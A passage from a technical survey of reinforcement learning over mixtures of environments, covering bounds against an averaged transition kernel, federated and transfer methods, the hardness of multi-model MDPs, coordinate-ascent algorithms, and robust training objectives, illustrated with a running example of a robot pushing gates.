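For the easy and hard gates, $\kappa_1$ is 1.6 and the bound is 144, while the true difference is 1.36. The bound is too large partly because $\kappa_1$ sums the differences over environments without dividing by $n$. A set of 100 gates, half easy and half hard, has the same average value and the same averaged kernel as the pair, but its bound is 7,200.

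A short derivation improves on this. Treat values as vectors over starting states and transition rules as matrices, let $V_i$ be the policy's value in environment $i$, and let $\bar V$ be the average of these values. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the averaged kernel from the one for each environment, then averaging, gives

$$\bar V-V_{\bar P}=\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i(P_i^\pi-\bar P^\pi)(V_i-V_{\bar P})+\gamma\bar P^\pi(\bar V-V_{\bar P})$$

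We can subtract $V_{\bar P}$ inside the sum because the differences $P_i^\pi-\bar P^\pi$ sum to zero. Even without this subtraction, bounding $V_i$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ lets us replace $\kappa_1$ by $\kappa_1/(2n)$ in Lemma 2. Subtracting $V_{\bar P}$ makes each term a product of two small differences. If every $P_i^\pi$ is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the average, the simulation lemma gives $|V_i-V_{\bar P}|\le\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the result is at most $2\gamma^2\delta^2/(1-\gamma)^3$.

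| Chances that a push succeeds | True difference | Lemma 2 | With $\kappa_1/(2n)$ | Squared form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.36 | 144 | 36 | 259 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.012 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0005 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

All three bounds are vacuous for the original gates. For similar environments, the squared form shrinks fastest, as the covariance calculation for two gates in a row suggested.

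A second constant, $\kappa_2$, measures how much the gradient of the value with respect to the policy differs between environments. It is the average distance between each environment's gradient and the mean gradient, taken at the policy where this average is largest. At the priced gate, when the policy tries with probability 0.533, increasing that probability slightly raises the value in A at a rate of 0.48 and lowers it in B at the same rate. The mean gradient is zero, so training on the mixture stops there, but training on either environment alone would continue to change the policy.

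Jin and colleagues use $\kappa_2$ to analyze PAvg, their algorithm that averages policies instead of value tables. They state in a theorem that the best policy found in $T$ iterations falls short of the optimum for the mixture by at most a constant times $\kappa_2+1/\sqrt T$. The proof in their appendix supports only a weaker bound. It bounds the squared size of the smallest gradient in those iterations by terms of order $\kappa_2$ and $1/\sqrt T$, but the shortfall depends on the unsquared size, so the rates should be $\sqrt{\kappa_2}$ and $T^{-1/4}$. For a $\kappa_2$ of 0.01, the corresponding term becomes 0.1 instead of 0.01, before constants that include the number of states.

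### A common part and an individual part

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated UCBVI*, describe heterogeneity by splitting each kernel in two:

$$P_i(s'|s,a)=(1-\varepsilon_p)\,P^{c}(s'|s,a)+\varepsilon_p\,P_i^{\mathrm{ind}}(s'|s,a)$$

Every transition comes from a shared kernel $P^c$ with probability $1-\varepsilon_p$ and otherwise from a kernel specific to environment $i$. For the two gates, $\varepsilon_p$ is 0.8, so a push is a fair coin toss with probability 0.2. Otherwise, it succeeds at the easy gate and fails at the hard one. This split suits algorithms that explore, because they can't choose how many observations each environment contributes but can still treat most of the pooled observations as draws from a single kernel.

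The smallest possible $\varepsilon_p$ is 1 minus the probability mass common to all the environments' kernels, at the state and action where that mass is smallest. For two environments, this is the largest TV between their kernels. For more than two, it can be far larger than the TV between any pair. Suppose there are 101 landing spots and 101 environments, and environment $i$ sends the robot to any spot except spot $i$ with equal probability. Any two of these kernels differ by a TV of only 0.01, but no spot is possible in all of them, so they have no common mass and $\varepsilon_p$ is 1. Two deterministic simulators whose outcomes differ by a millimetre also have no common mass.

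Labbi and colleagues infer from the split that the sum of absolute differences between $P^c$ and $P_i$ is at most $\varepsilon_p$. The bound should be $2\varepsilon_p$, because that sum equals 2 when two distributions don't overlap. This error affects the constants but leaves the rates unchanged.

Their guarantee concerns regret during learning: the total shortfall over $T$ episodes against the best shared policy, averaged over $M$ agents. With episodes of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and rewards that differ between agents by at most $\varepsilon_r$, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to

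$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3|S||A|T}{M}}+H^3|S|^2|A|+TH\,(H\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_r)$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Divided by $T$, the first two terms vanish as learning continues, but $H^2\varepsilon_p$ remains. An episode can't lose more than $H$, so this term is vacuous once $\varepsilon_p$ exceeds $1/H$, which is 1% for episodes of 100 steps. The explicit version in the appendix multiplies the term by about 1,600 and a logarithmic factor. Even with that factor set to 1, $\varepsilon_p$ would have to be below about six in a million.

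Labbi and colleagues call the $H^2$ scaling unavoidable and support this with an example equivalent to Lobel and Parr's walkway, where the agent falls with probability $\varepsilon_p$ at each step. The example shows that one policy's value can differ by $\varepsilon_pH^2/4$ between environments, but it has only one action, so every policy has zero regret. Regret becomes possible with a second action, for example if leaning left is safe in the first environment and risky in the second, and leaning right is the reverse. Over 100 steps with a 1% risk of falling at each risky step, the best policy for one environment then has a regret of 36.6 in the other.

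This still doesn't prove that learning regret must contain the term, because that regret is measured against the best *shared* policy. The agents could in principle try every deterministic shared policy, average their returns and gradually settle on the best one. Their regret per episode would then fall to zero at any level of heterogeneity, though there are far too many policies for this to work in practice. The lasting term therefore comes from using a fast method that learns one common model.

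### Correcting the mismatch with some deployment data

A learner with a few observations from the deployment environment can correct for the mismatch. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (Luo, Gan and Cong, 2026) studies a target environment with little recorded data and several source environments with more. The method estimates the value of each state-action pair as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. It fits the coefficients for all environments together and penalises the absolute differences between the target's coefficients and an average of the sources' coefficients, weighted by each source's share of the source data. It repeats the fit with updated estimates of future value each time, and returns a policy for the target alone.

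For source $k$, let $h_k$ be the sum of absolute differences between its reward coefficients and the target's, plus the same quantity for the transition densities, integrated over next states. The weighted discrepancy is $h_w=\sum_k w_kh_k$. The bound on regret in the target has the order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\text{approximation error}+\sqrt{q/n}+\min\big\{\sqrt{s}\,\lambda,\ \sqrt{h_w\lambda},\ h_w\big\}+\gamma^{m}R_{\max}\Big)$$

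with $\lambda=\sqrt{\log q/n_0}$. Here $q$ is the number of coefficients, $n$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of all transitions and of target transitions used in each round, and $s$ is the largest number of coefficients that need correction in any round. The last term, with $m$ rounds and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, is what remains of the initial guess.

The minimum in the middle is the correction term, which can shrink with more target data. For $q=100$, $s=5$ and $h_w=0.5$, ignoring constants, it is 0.15 with 1,000 target transitions per round and 0.05 with 10,000. More source data shrink the pooled term $\sqrt{q/n}$ but can't reduce the correction in the same way, so the sources' mismatch becomes the larger problem. According to Luo and colleagues, the correction is no larger in order than the pooled term if $n_0$ is at least of order $h_w^2n_s^2\log q/q^2$, where $n_s$ is the number of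 source transitions, so doubling the source data quadruples this requirement.

The discrepancy $h_w$ adds the absolute differences between the target and each source, so opposite differences can't cancel as they did when a mixture of two gates matched a gate unlike either of them. Luo and colleagues prove a separate theorem for environments that share a kernel and differ only in rewards. It uses the difference between the target and the weighted average of the sources, which lets opposite errors offset each other.

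The theorem for differing kernels requires the recorded data to cover the whole state space and every action. It also requires transition densities that vary smoothly with the current state, which rules out deterministic simulators and abrupt contacts. Finally, the sum of the absolute coefficients that represent an expected future value must be bounded by a constant that does not grow with $p$, the number of basis functions per action. This last condition is a problem for one of the two families of basis functions that the theorem allows.

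If that future value is 1 everywhere, the coefficients must reproduce a constant function. B-splines are small overlapping bumps, and under the theorem's scaling, representing a constant with them takes about $p$ coefficients of size $1/\sqrt p$ each. Their sum grows as $\sqrt p$, so no environment can satisfy the condition once the basis is fine enough. Wavelets, the other family, avoid this problem because they can represent a constant with a few coarse functions, but Luo and colleagues used B-splines in their experiments.

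## Computing the best single policy for given weights

The regret bounds assumed that the best policy for the mixture was already known. Finding the best policy is routine in a single MDP. Dynamic programming works backward from the end of the episode, choosing the best action in each state and recording that state's value. This method fails in a mixture because the right weights for the environments in a state depend on the policy's earlier actions, which a backward pass has not yet chosen.

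Suppose that the priced gate, where each try costs 0.2, opening earns 1 and leaving earns 0.3, stands behind a first gate with the same kind of hinge. The robot can push the first gate once, in which case a failure ends the episode, or climb over it for a cost of 0.05, which always works. At the priced gate it must then commit itself, either to trying until the gate opens or to leaving. With equal weights on A, where pushes and tries succeed with probability 0.9, and B, where they succeed with probability 0.1, the four policies have these values:

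| First gate | Then keep trying | Then leave |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Climb over | −0.161 | 0.25 |

Trying is better after a successful push, which is evidence for A, but leaving is better after climbing, which gives no evidence. In the thesis on multi-model MDPs, Steimle makes the general point that value iteration, the standard form of dynamic programming, does not apply because the models couple the actions. Evaluating a given policy is still easy, since one can run the backward recursion in each environment separately and average the results.

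### How hard the exact problem is

Proposition 2.6 of the thesis states, "Solving the non-adaptive problem for an MMDP is NP-hard." An MMDP is a multi-model MDP, here with a fixed number of steps, and the non-adaptive problem is to find the policy with the highest weighted value among those that see only the current state and time step. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Steimle credits the first proof to Le Tallec. In *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) credit Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch with the same result for episodes without a fixed end.

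The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a mixture of environments. 3-SAT asks whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause such as "$u_1$ or not $u_2$ or $u_3$" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. Each variable becomes a state in which the robot chooses true or false, and each clause becomes an environment. In a clause's environment, a choice that satisfies the clause leads to a safe end state, and any other choice leads to the next variable. If the robot runs out of variables, it receives a penalty of 1. The policy must make the same choices in every environment, so it avoids the penalty in all of them exactly when its choices solve the puzzle.

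This construction needs one environment per clause, so it does not show that mixtures of two environments are hard. It also applies only to finding the exact optimum. With equal weights, the average cost is the share of unsatisfied clauses, and a robot that tosses a coin in every state leaves one in eight unsatisfied on average if each clause has three different variables. The thesis also proves that finding the best policy that may use the whole history is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder still.

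One can still solve small problems exactly. Steimle writes the task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0–1 variable for each state, action and time step marks the chosen action. Each environment has its own value for each state and time step. Constraints keep this value from exceeding what the chosen action yields there, and a large constant switches them off for the other actions. All environments share the 0–1 variables, so they must share one policy. One of Su and Petrik's benchmarks, a pest-control problem with 51 states, 5 actions, 50 steps and 1,000 environments, would need 12,750 0–1 variables and 12.75 million of these constraints.

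### The gradient of the mixture

For larger problems, one usually improves a policy in small steps. Let $v_i(s)$ be the value of the policy from state $s$ in environment $i$, and $q_i(s,a)$ its value if the robot first takes action $a$. Then $v_i(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,q_i(s,a)$. A small change in the policy alters the choice in $s$ and also the value of every later state:

$$\nabla v_i(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,q_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,P_i(s'|s,a)\,\nabla v_i(s')$$

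Substituting this equation into itself again and again leaves one direct term per step, weighted by the chance of being in each state at that step. Those weights add up to the visitation distribution, so averaging over the environments gives

$$\nabla V_w(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i w_i\sum_s d_i(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,q_i(s,a)$$

Each environment contributes its own action values to the gradient, weighted by its own visitation distribution. The gradient under the averaged kernel has the same form but uses one visitation distribution and one set of action values, both from an environment that never occurs.

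At the priced gate on its own, suppose the robot tries with probability $x$ at every step and otherwise leaves. If a try succeeds with probability $p$, its value is

$$v=\frac{0.3+x(p-0.5)}{1-x(1-p)}$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is $0.43/(1-0.1x)^2$ in A and $-0.13/(1-0.9x)^2$ in B. With equal weights, these cancel at $x\approx0.533$. This is the best memoryless policy from the regret calculations, and its average value is 0.354.

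At this policy, the contributions of A and B to the gradient cancel. Each is the product of the steps spent at the gate and the difference in value between trying and leaving. In A, the robot spends 1.06 steps there and trying is worth 0.454 more than leaving, so the product is 0.480. In B, it spends 1.92 steps there and trying is worth 0.250 less, so the product is −0.480. Without the weighting by visits, the average difference would favour more trying. Under the averaged kernel, the derivative at the same policy is 0.279. It stays positive for every $x$, so gradient ascent on that kernel ends at always trying.

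Drawing one environment per episode and using each episode's complete returns gives an unbiased estimate of the mixture gradient. Many programs instead train a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each state, and judge an action by the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. This shortcut gives a biased estimate if the critic sees only the state, because the critic then blends the environments in proportion to the time the policy spends in that state in each one. At the priced gate, such a program would still increase trying at $x=0.533$ and would settle at about 0.80, where the average return is 0.3, no better than leaving at once. Giving the critic the environment's identity during training removes this error, and the policy itself can remain memoryless.

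### Randomising, or counting the tries

A robot without memory can't decide to give up after one failure, because it can't tell its second try from its first. Choosing at random at every step whether to keep trying is a crude way to limit how many tries it makes.

| Policy at the priced gate | Value in A | Value in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always try | 0.778 | −1 | −0.111 |
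| Try with probability 0.533 at each step | 0.542 | 0.167 | 0.354 |
| Try once, then leave | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Best policy for each environment, known in advance | 0.778 | 0.3 | 0.539 |

To try once and then leave, a policy only needs to know the current time step. The thesis proves that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the number of steps is fixed and the policy can choose actions differently at each step. A given state at a given time occurs at most once per episode, so the value is linear in the action probabilities there and is maximized by giving one action probability 1. If the policy doesn't know the time step, the same probability $x$ applies at every visit to the gate, so the value is no longer linear in $x$ and can peak between 0 and 1.

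The last row of the table is an upper bound that Steimle uses to judge approximate policies. It is the average of the best values obtained by solving each environment separately, and no single policy can beat it. There may be no policy that achieves the bound, as is the case here for any robot that has to try the hinge to learn about it.

### Coordinate ascent with dynamic programming

Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP, uses the same linearity. It searches for a deterministic policy with a separate rule for each time step, improving one step's rule at a time while holding the others fixed.

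Each round starts with the forward pass described earlier, which gives the adjusted weights $b_{t,i}(s)$, the joint probabilities of environment $i$ and state $s$ at step $t$ under the current policy. A backward pass then works back from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the largest $\sum_i b_{t,i}(s)\,q_{t,i}(s,a)$. It computes the action values $q_{t,i}(s,a)$ using the rules just chosen for later steps. The weights are still correct because they depend on the rules for earlier steps, which the backward pass has not yet changed. The rounds continue until the return stops rising.

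The robot has three steps at the priced gate and gets no reward if the gate is still shut at the end. Weight-Select-Update (WSU), the earlier algorithm that keeps the initial weights throughout, produces a policy that tries twice and then leaves, which is worth 0.413. (Under those weights, trying and leaving tie at the last step, and we assume the robot leaves.) CADP's forward pass gives A and B weights of 0.5 and 0.5 at the first step, 0.05 and 0.45 at the second, and 0.005 and 0.405 at the third. At the third step, leaving is now clearly best. At the second, trying scores $0.05\times0.73+0.45\times0.17=0.113$ and leaving scores 0.15, so the robot leaves. At the first, trying scores 0.45 and leaving scores 0.3, so the robot tries. The new policy therefore tries once and then leaves, and the next round doesn't change it.

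Su and Petrik prove that no round of CADP lowers the return. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must stop, though it may take exponentially many rounds in the worst case. It stops at a local maximum, where no change in a single state would help. In the example with two gates in a row, WSU climbs and then leaves, for a return of 0.25. CADP cannot improve on this, because the better policy, pushing and then trying, requires changing two actions at once, and either change alone lowers the return. Starting CADP from WSU, as Su and Petrik do, therefore leaves it at 0.25 here, whereas starting from any policy that pushes would lead to 0.30.

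Their benchmarks draw training environments from a posterior distribution and test on fresh draws from the same posterior, so they measure how well each method solves the mixture when the deployment dynamics don't shift. The oracle in the table of mean returns knows each test environment and acts optimally in it.

| Problem | CADP | WSU | Averaged kernel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 203 | 201 | 210 |
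| Pest control, 1,000 training environments | −361 | −542 | −704 | −168 |
| Pest control, 100 training environments | −1,067 | −1,915 | −2,147 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

In the smaller pest-control problem, CADP closes 82% of the gap between WSU and the oracle. But in river swimming, inventory and HIV treatment, solving the averaged kernel does as well as CADP or nearly as well. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) reports that the benefit of solving the mixture instead of averaging the models tends to grow with the variance among them, and that averaging can be near-optimal when they are similar. This pattern would explain the difference between the problems.

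CADP took 70 minutes on the larger pest-control problem and 5.4 minutes on the smaller one, compared with 28 and 0.36 minutes for the averaged kernel. On the smaller problem, CADP reached essentially the same return by the third round whether it started from WSU's policy, the averaged kernel's policy or a random policy. A natural-gradient method, which follows the mixture gradient, had exactly the same means and standard deviations as WSU on all five problems. It probably started from WSU's policy and never changed it, so these results are little evidence of how well gradient methods can do.

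### Averaging tables and averaging policies

Federated algorithms face the same optimisation problem with the environments on separate machines. QAvg, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues that averages tables of action values, solves the averaged kernel. After $t$ updates, with $E$ local updates between averages, no entry differs from its optimal value there by more than

$$\frac{16\gamma E}{(1-\gamma)^3(t+E)}$$

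For $\gamma=0.9$ and $E=10$, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 1.44 million updates, even though the theorem assumes each agent knows its own transition probabilities exactly. More frequent averaging speeds up convergence but does not change the limit, so it does not make QAvg a method for finding the best policy for the mixture.

In PAvg, each agent takes gradient steps on the return in its own environment, projecting the result back onto valid probabilities, and a server averages the policies. With one step between averages, this is ordinary gradient ascent on the mixture as long as no action probability reaches 0 or 1, and at the priced gate it would settle at 0.533. With many local steps, the agent in A drifts towards always trying and the agent in B towards leaving, and the average of their policies need not maximize any objective. The bound of Jin and colleagues contains terms that grow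 with the number of local steps $E$ and one that shrinks, so an intermediate number is best.

PAvg's guarantee leaves a shortfall that depends on $\kappa_2$, which measures how much the environments' gradients differ. Some such term is expected, because a guarantee that a moderate number of gradient steps always reaches the best common policy would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. In the example with two gates in a row, gradient ascent that starts close to the policy of climbing and leaving ends at that policy, with a value of 0.25. The 2025 paper by Labbi, Mangold and colleagues proves global convergence rates for federated policy gradient with softmax policies, which compute action probabilities from exponentials of adjustable scores. Its guarantee also leaves a gap that depends on how much the environments differ.

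### Steering the policy towards shared states

Another family of methods adds the assumption that good policies for different environments visit similar states. In *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained policies to balance an inverted pendulum under gravities of 5 and 10. The policies' most frequent actions differed, but both kept the pendulum slow and close to upright most of the time. If this holds in general, an engineer can pool data from all the environments to learn which states a good policy should visit, even though the actions that lead there differ.

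The SRPO method maximises the return subject to $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|\zeta)<\varepsilon$, where $d_\pi$ is the policy's state distribution and $\zeta$ is that of an optimal policy under other dynamics. In practice, it adds $\lambda\log\big(\zeta(s)/d_\pi(s)\big)$ to the reward. Samples from $\zeta$ are unavailable, so SRPO instead uses the 20% or 50% of states in each batch with the highest estimated values. It trains a classifier to distinguish these states from the rest and uses the classifier's odds to estimate $\zeta(s)/d_\pi(s)$.

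In the theory, two environments are homomorphous if, whenever some action can lead from $s$ to $s'$ in one, some action can do so in the other. If transitions are deterministic and rewards depend only on the states, both environments allow the same paths through the states, so the best path is the same. With random transitions, the best policies can differ. The easy and hard gates with a steady reward are homomorphous, but their best policies spend 11% and 22% of their time at the gate.

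*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of equal reachability. In its example, a robot crosses a grid in which one block of lava is in a different row on each map, so the best route on one map passes through states that the best route on another must avoid. The paper's method, ASOR, imitates an expert only on globally accessible states, those that some policy can reach in every environment. It limits the distance between the policy's visitation distribution in each environment and the expert's distribution restricted to those states.

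The guarantee assumes that any one-step transition in one environment has a replacement of at most $M$ steps in every other, with a reward discrepancy of at most $R_s$. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment, then the policy's average return falls short by at most

$$\frac{2R_s+6\lambda_r+2R_{\max}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

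where $\lambda_r$ is the most that the reward can change per unit of action. The comparison is with the best of the policies that are each optimal for one environment, which can be worse than the best common policy. At the priced gate, that means 0.3 instead of 0.354. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is also vacuous once $\lambda_r$ exceeds one sixth.

Xue and colleagues stress that their bound is linear in $1/(1-\gamma)$, where earlier ones are quadratic. The improvement comes from assuming that visit distributions, rather than transition kernels, are close, as in the bound $\mathrm{TV}(d_P^\pi,d_Q^\pi)/(1-\gamma)$ for a fixed policy. It doesn't come from the restriction to accessible states, which excludes nothing under the theorem's accessibility assumption. If every transition in one environment has a replacement in the others, and all episodes start from the same distribution,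 then any state reachable in one environment is reachable in all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case the method was designed for, where some states can be reached in one environment but not in another.

### When good policies must visit different states

Suppose the only way to a goal is a corridor on the left in one environment and on the right in another. Neither corridor is globally accessible, so the restricted target contains neither. If a robot must spend at least 30% of its time in a corridor to reach the goal, every successful policy has a total variation of at least 0.3 from the target, and any limit below 0.3 rules out success.

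The problem also arises at the priced gate, where every state can be reached in both environments but not every state is worth reaching in both. The best policy in A always tries the gate, so its target visitation distribution covers only time at the gate and time after passing through it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the visitation distribution of a robot in B that always tries is 0.416 from this target in total variation, and that of a robot that leaves is 0.90 away. The constraint therefore favours trying, which is a serious mistake in B. If the target came from B's expert instead, the constraint would discourage trying in A.

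The practical version of ASOR gives a higher reward to states that have both high estimated values and high estimated visit counts in the pooled data, instead of computing the set of accessible states. A state that is very common in one environment and impossible in another may therefore still get the higher reward.

Xue and colleagues combined recorded data from three versions of each of three simulated robots: the original, one with three times the body mass, and one in a medium ten times as dense. They added SRPO and ASOR separately to MAPLE, an algorithm that infers the dynamics from recent experience. Over twelve datasets, the average normalised score was 0.36 for MAPLE alone, 0.40 with SRPO and 0.45 with ASOR. About two thirds of ASOR's gain over MAPLE came from the hopping robot. On the two walking datasets with the best data, CQL, a standard algorithm that does not account for changing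 dynamics, beat all of these methods. Choosing the favoured states at random lowered the average to 0.34, so the selection matters. Choosing them by values alone or visit counts alone gave about 0.40.

A second test added SRPO and ASOR separately to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in an obstacle-race game with ten maps. The success rate rose from 0.361 with PPO alone to 0.376 with SRPO and 0.387 with ASOR. SRPO also raised the rate at which the agent got trapped from 0.012 to 0.038, while ASOR lowered it to 0.005. Trampolines and floor layouts differ between the maps, so states that help on one can be useless or harmful on another. The increase under SRPO is consistent with the agent imitating states from the wrong map.

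## Choosing the weights: average, tail, worst case or fitted to data

The algorithms in the previous section find the best policy for given weights. When the frequencies of the environments are known, they leave little choice about the weights. But an engineer who randomises friction in a simulator usually knows only a plausible range, so they have to choose the weights, and that choice determines which environments the policy will handle badly.

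### Four objectives at the priced gate

Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the value of a policy in environment $i$ and $V_i^*$ for the best value that any policy attains there. Three objectives are easy to state:

$$\text{mean: }\max_\pi\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)\qquad\text{worst case: }\max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi)\qquad\text{minimax regret: }\min_\pi\max_i\,[V_i^*-V_i(\pi)]$$

The fourth, the tail mean or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of environments, counted by weight:

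$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\min_u\sum_i u_iV_i(\pi)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le u_i\le \frac{w_i}{\varepsilon},\ \ \sum_i u_i=1$$

The minimum gives the worst environment as much weight as its cap allows, then the next worst, and so on. The minimum equals the mean when $\varepsilon=1$ and the worst case when $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the smallest weight.

The table gives the best memoryless policy for each objective at the priced gate, starting from equal weights on the easy hinge (A) and the stiff one (B).

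| Objective | Chance of trying | Value in A | Value in B | Largest regret | Weight of B for which the mean gives the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 50% |
| Tail mean, $\varepsilon=0.8$ | 0.350 | 0.456 | 0.234 | 0.322 | 62.5% |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.478 | 77% or more |
| Minimax regret | 0.630 | 0.589 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 41% |

Setting the derivative of the weighted mean to zero gives the last column. Training for the worst case produces the policy that would be best on average if at least 77% of the hinges were stiff. Minimax regret instead shifts weight towards the easy gate, because a robot that gives up too soon loses more there. Both objectives count as robust, but compared with training on the mean, worst-case training makes the robot try less and minimax regret makes it try more.

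### A game against the weights

All four objectives describe a game in which an engineer picks a policy and an adversary then picks weights $u$ to minimize the average value or, for minimax regret, to maximize the average regret. The adversary has no choice of weights for the mean, can choose weights up to a cap for the tail mean, and can choose any weights for the other two objectives.

The engineer can look for the policy and the worst weights by alternating between them if the order of play makes no difference:

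$$\max_\pi\min_u\sum_iu_iV_i(\pi)=\min_u\max_\pi\sum_iu_iV_i(\pi)$$

This holds if the engineer may draw one of several policies at random at the start of each episode, because the achievable combinations of values then form a convex set. At the priced gate, it holds even without such draws. As the robot tries more often, each further gain in A comes with a larger loss in B, so the curve of achievable values is concave. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses this kind of exchange to derive bounds on worst-case regret from bounds on average regret under a prior over environments.

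Some forms of alternation fail even when the equality holds. Suppose the adversary always puts all the weight on the environment with the largest regret, and the engineer then finds the best policy for those weights. If the adversary starts with A, the robot learns to always try, which has a regret of 1.3 in B. The adversary switches to B, and the robot learns to leave at once, which has a regret of 0.478 in A. The adversary then switches back to A, and the cycle repeats forever. If the weights move only a little each round, they settle near 41% for B.

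In the worst-case game, one standard way to adjust the weights in small steps is to multiply each by $e^{-\eta V_i(\pi)}$ and rescale. After $T$ rounds with a suitable $\eta$, the engineer deploys one of the $T$ policies, drawn at random for each episode. With $n$ environments and values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the worst-case expected value of this random choice is at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{\log n/(2T)}$ below the best possible. For 100 environments and values up to 10, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.5 takes about 921 rounds. The guarantee holds only if every round finds the exact best policy for the current weights, which is NP-hard for memoryless policies.

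Programs that train neural networks usually update both players in small gradient steps. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) warn in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* that these updates can stop at points where a gradient step would change neither player, even though the policy is not the robust one.

### Training on the worst episodes

The mean return can be close to its maximum even if the policy does very badly in part of the parameter range, as *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) points out. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) therefore train on the tail mean. Their algorithm draws a batch of simulator parameters, runs one episode with each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns. With a batch of 240 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each update uses 24 episodes.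 Starting with a small $\varepsilon$ made learning unstable, so they used every episode for the first 100 of 200 updates.

The formula ranks environments by expected return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, so a low return caused by bad luck counts the same as one caused by a bad environment. Suppose every gate is known to open with probability 0.5 per try, so the environment is not uncertain. Always trying then has an expected return of 0.6, twice that of leaving. But in the unluckiest tenth of episodes, a robot that always tries earns −0.05 on average, so leaving looks better if only those episodes are compared. Ranking episodes may suit an engineer who wants few bad episodes, but that aim differs from doing well in every environment.

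Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They evaluated the policies on a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All episodes ($\varepsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
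| Worst 40% | 3,126 | 1,241 | 3,412 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean came from varying the parameters at all. Training on the worst 10% lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. However, training on the worst 40% gave a slightly lower 10th percentile than training on everything, and training on the worst 5% did worse than training on the worst 10% on all three measures. Gradient noise may explain part of that last decline, since there were only 12 episodes per update.

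### Staying close to the worst environment

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, try to raise the mean and the worst case together. They start from a lower bound on the value in the worst environment, which I write here for a fixed policy:

$$\min_iV_i(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_iw_iV_i(\pi)-\frac{2\,r_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_iw_i\,\delta_i$$

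Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\delta_i$ is the expected total variation between the worst environment's kernel and environment $i$'s when the policy runs in the worst environment, maximized over time steps. The bound is a form of the simulation lemma, averaged over the mixture. When the policy changes, the bound also subtracts a term that grows with the size of the change.

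The bound suggests improving the worst case by raising the mean or by shifting the weights towards environments that resemble the worst one. It is usually too loose to be useful as a numerical guarantee. For the robot that always pushes at the steady-reward gates, the mean is 6.819, the average discrepancy is 0.4 and the penalty is 72, so the bound guarantees only that the worst value is at least about −65, while the true value is 4.737.

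The algorithm, MRPO, uses the bound to score environments. After each update it finds the worst environment in a fresh sample, then trains on environment $i$ only if

$$V_i(\pi)-V_{\text{worst}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|p_i-p_{\text{worst}}\|$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of simulator parameters. The constant $\kappa$ replaces the factor in the bound, which Jiang and colleagues found would leave too few environments to train on. With $\kappa=0$ the method trains on everything, and with a very large $\kappa$ it trains only on the worst environment. In their tests on the hopping robot, a constant value of 5 gave the best mean and 60 the best worst case, so they raised $\kappa$ gradually during training.

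Oddly, the rule can exclude an environment where the policy does badly if its parameters are far from those of the worst environment. Suppose stiffness runs from 0 to 1, the policy earns 5 at the stiffest gate, which is its worst, and $\kappa$ is 4. A gate of stiffness 0.9 where it earns 5.5 stays in the training set, but a gate of stiffness 0.2 where it earns 6 drops out, even though the policy may also be doing badly there for a different reason. Jiang and colleagues noticed that bad environments lie further apart as the number of parameters grows, and in their experiments they compared each environment's score with those of the worst 10% rather than only the worst.

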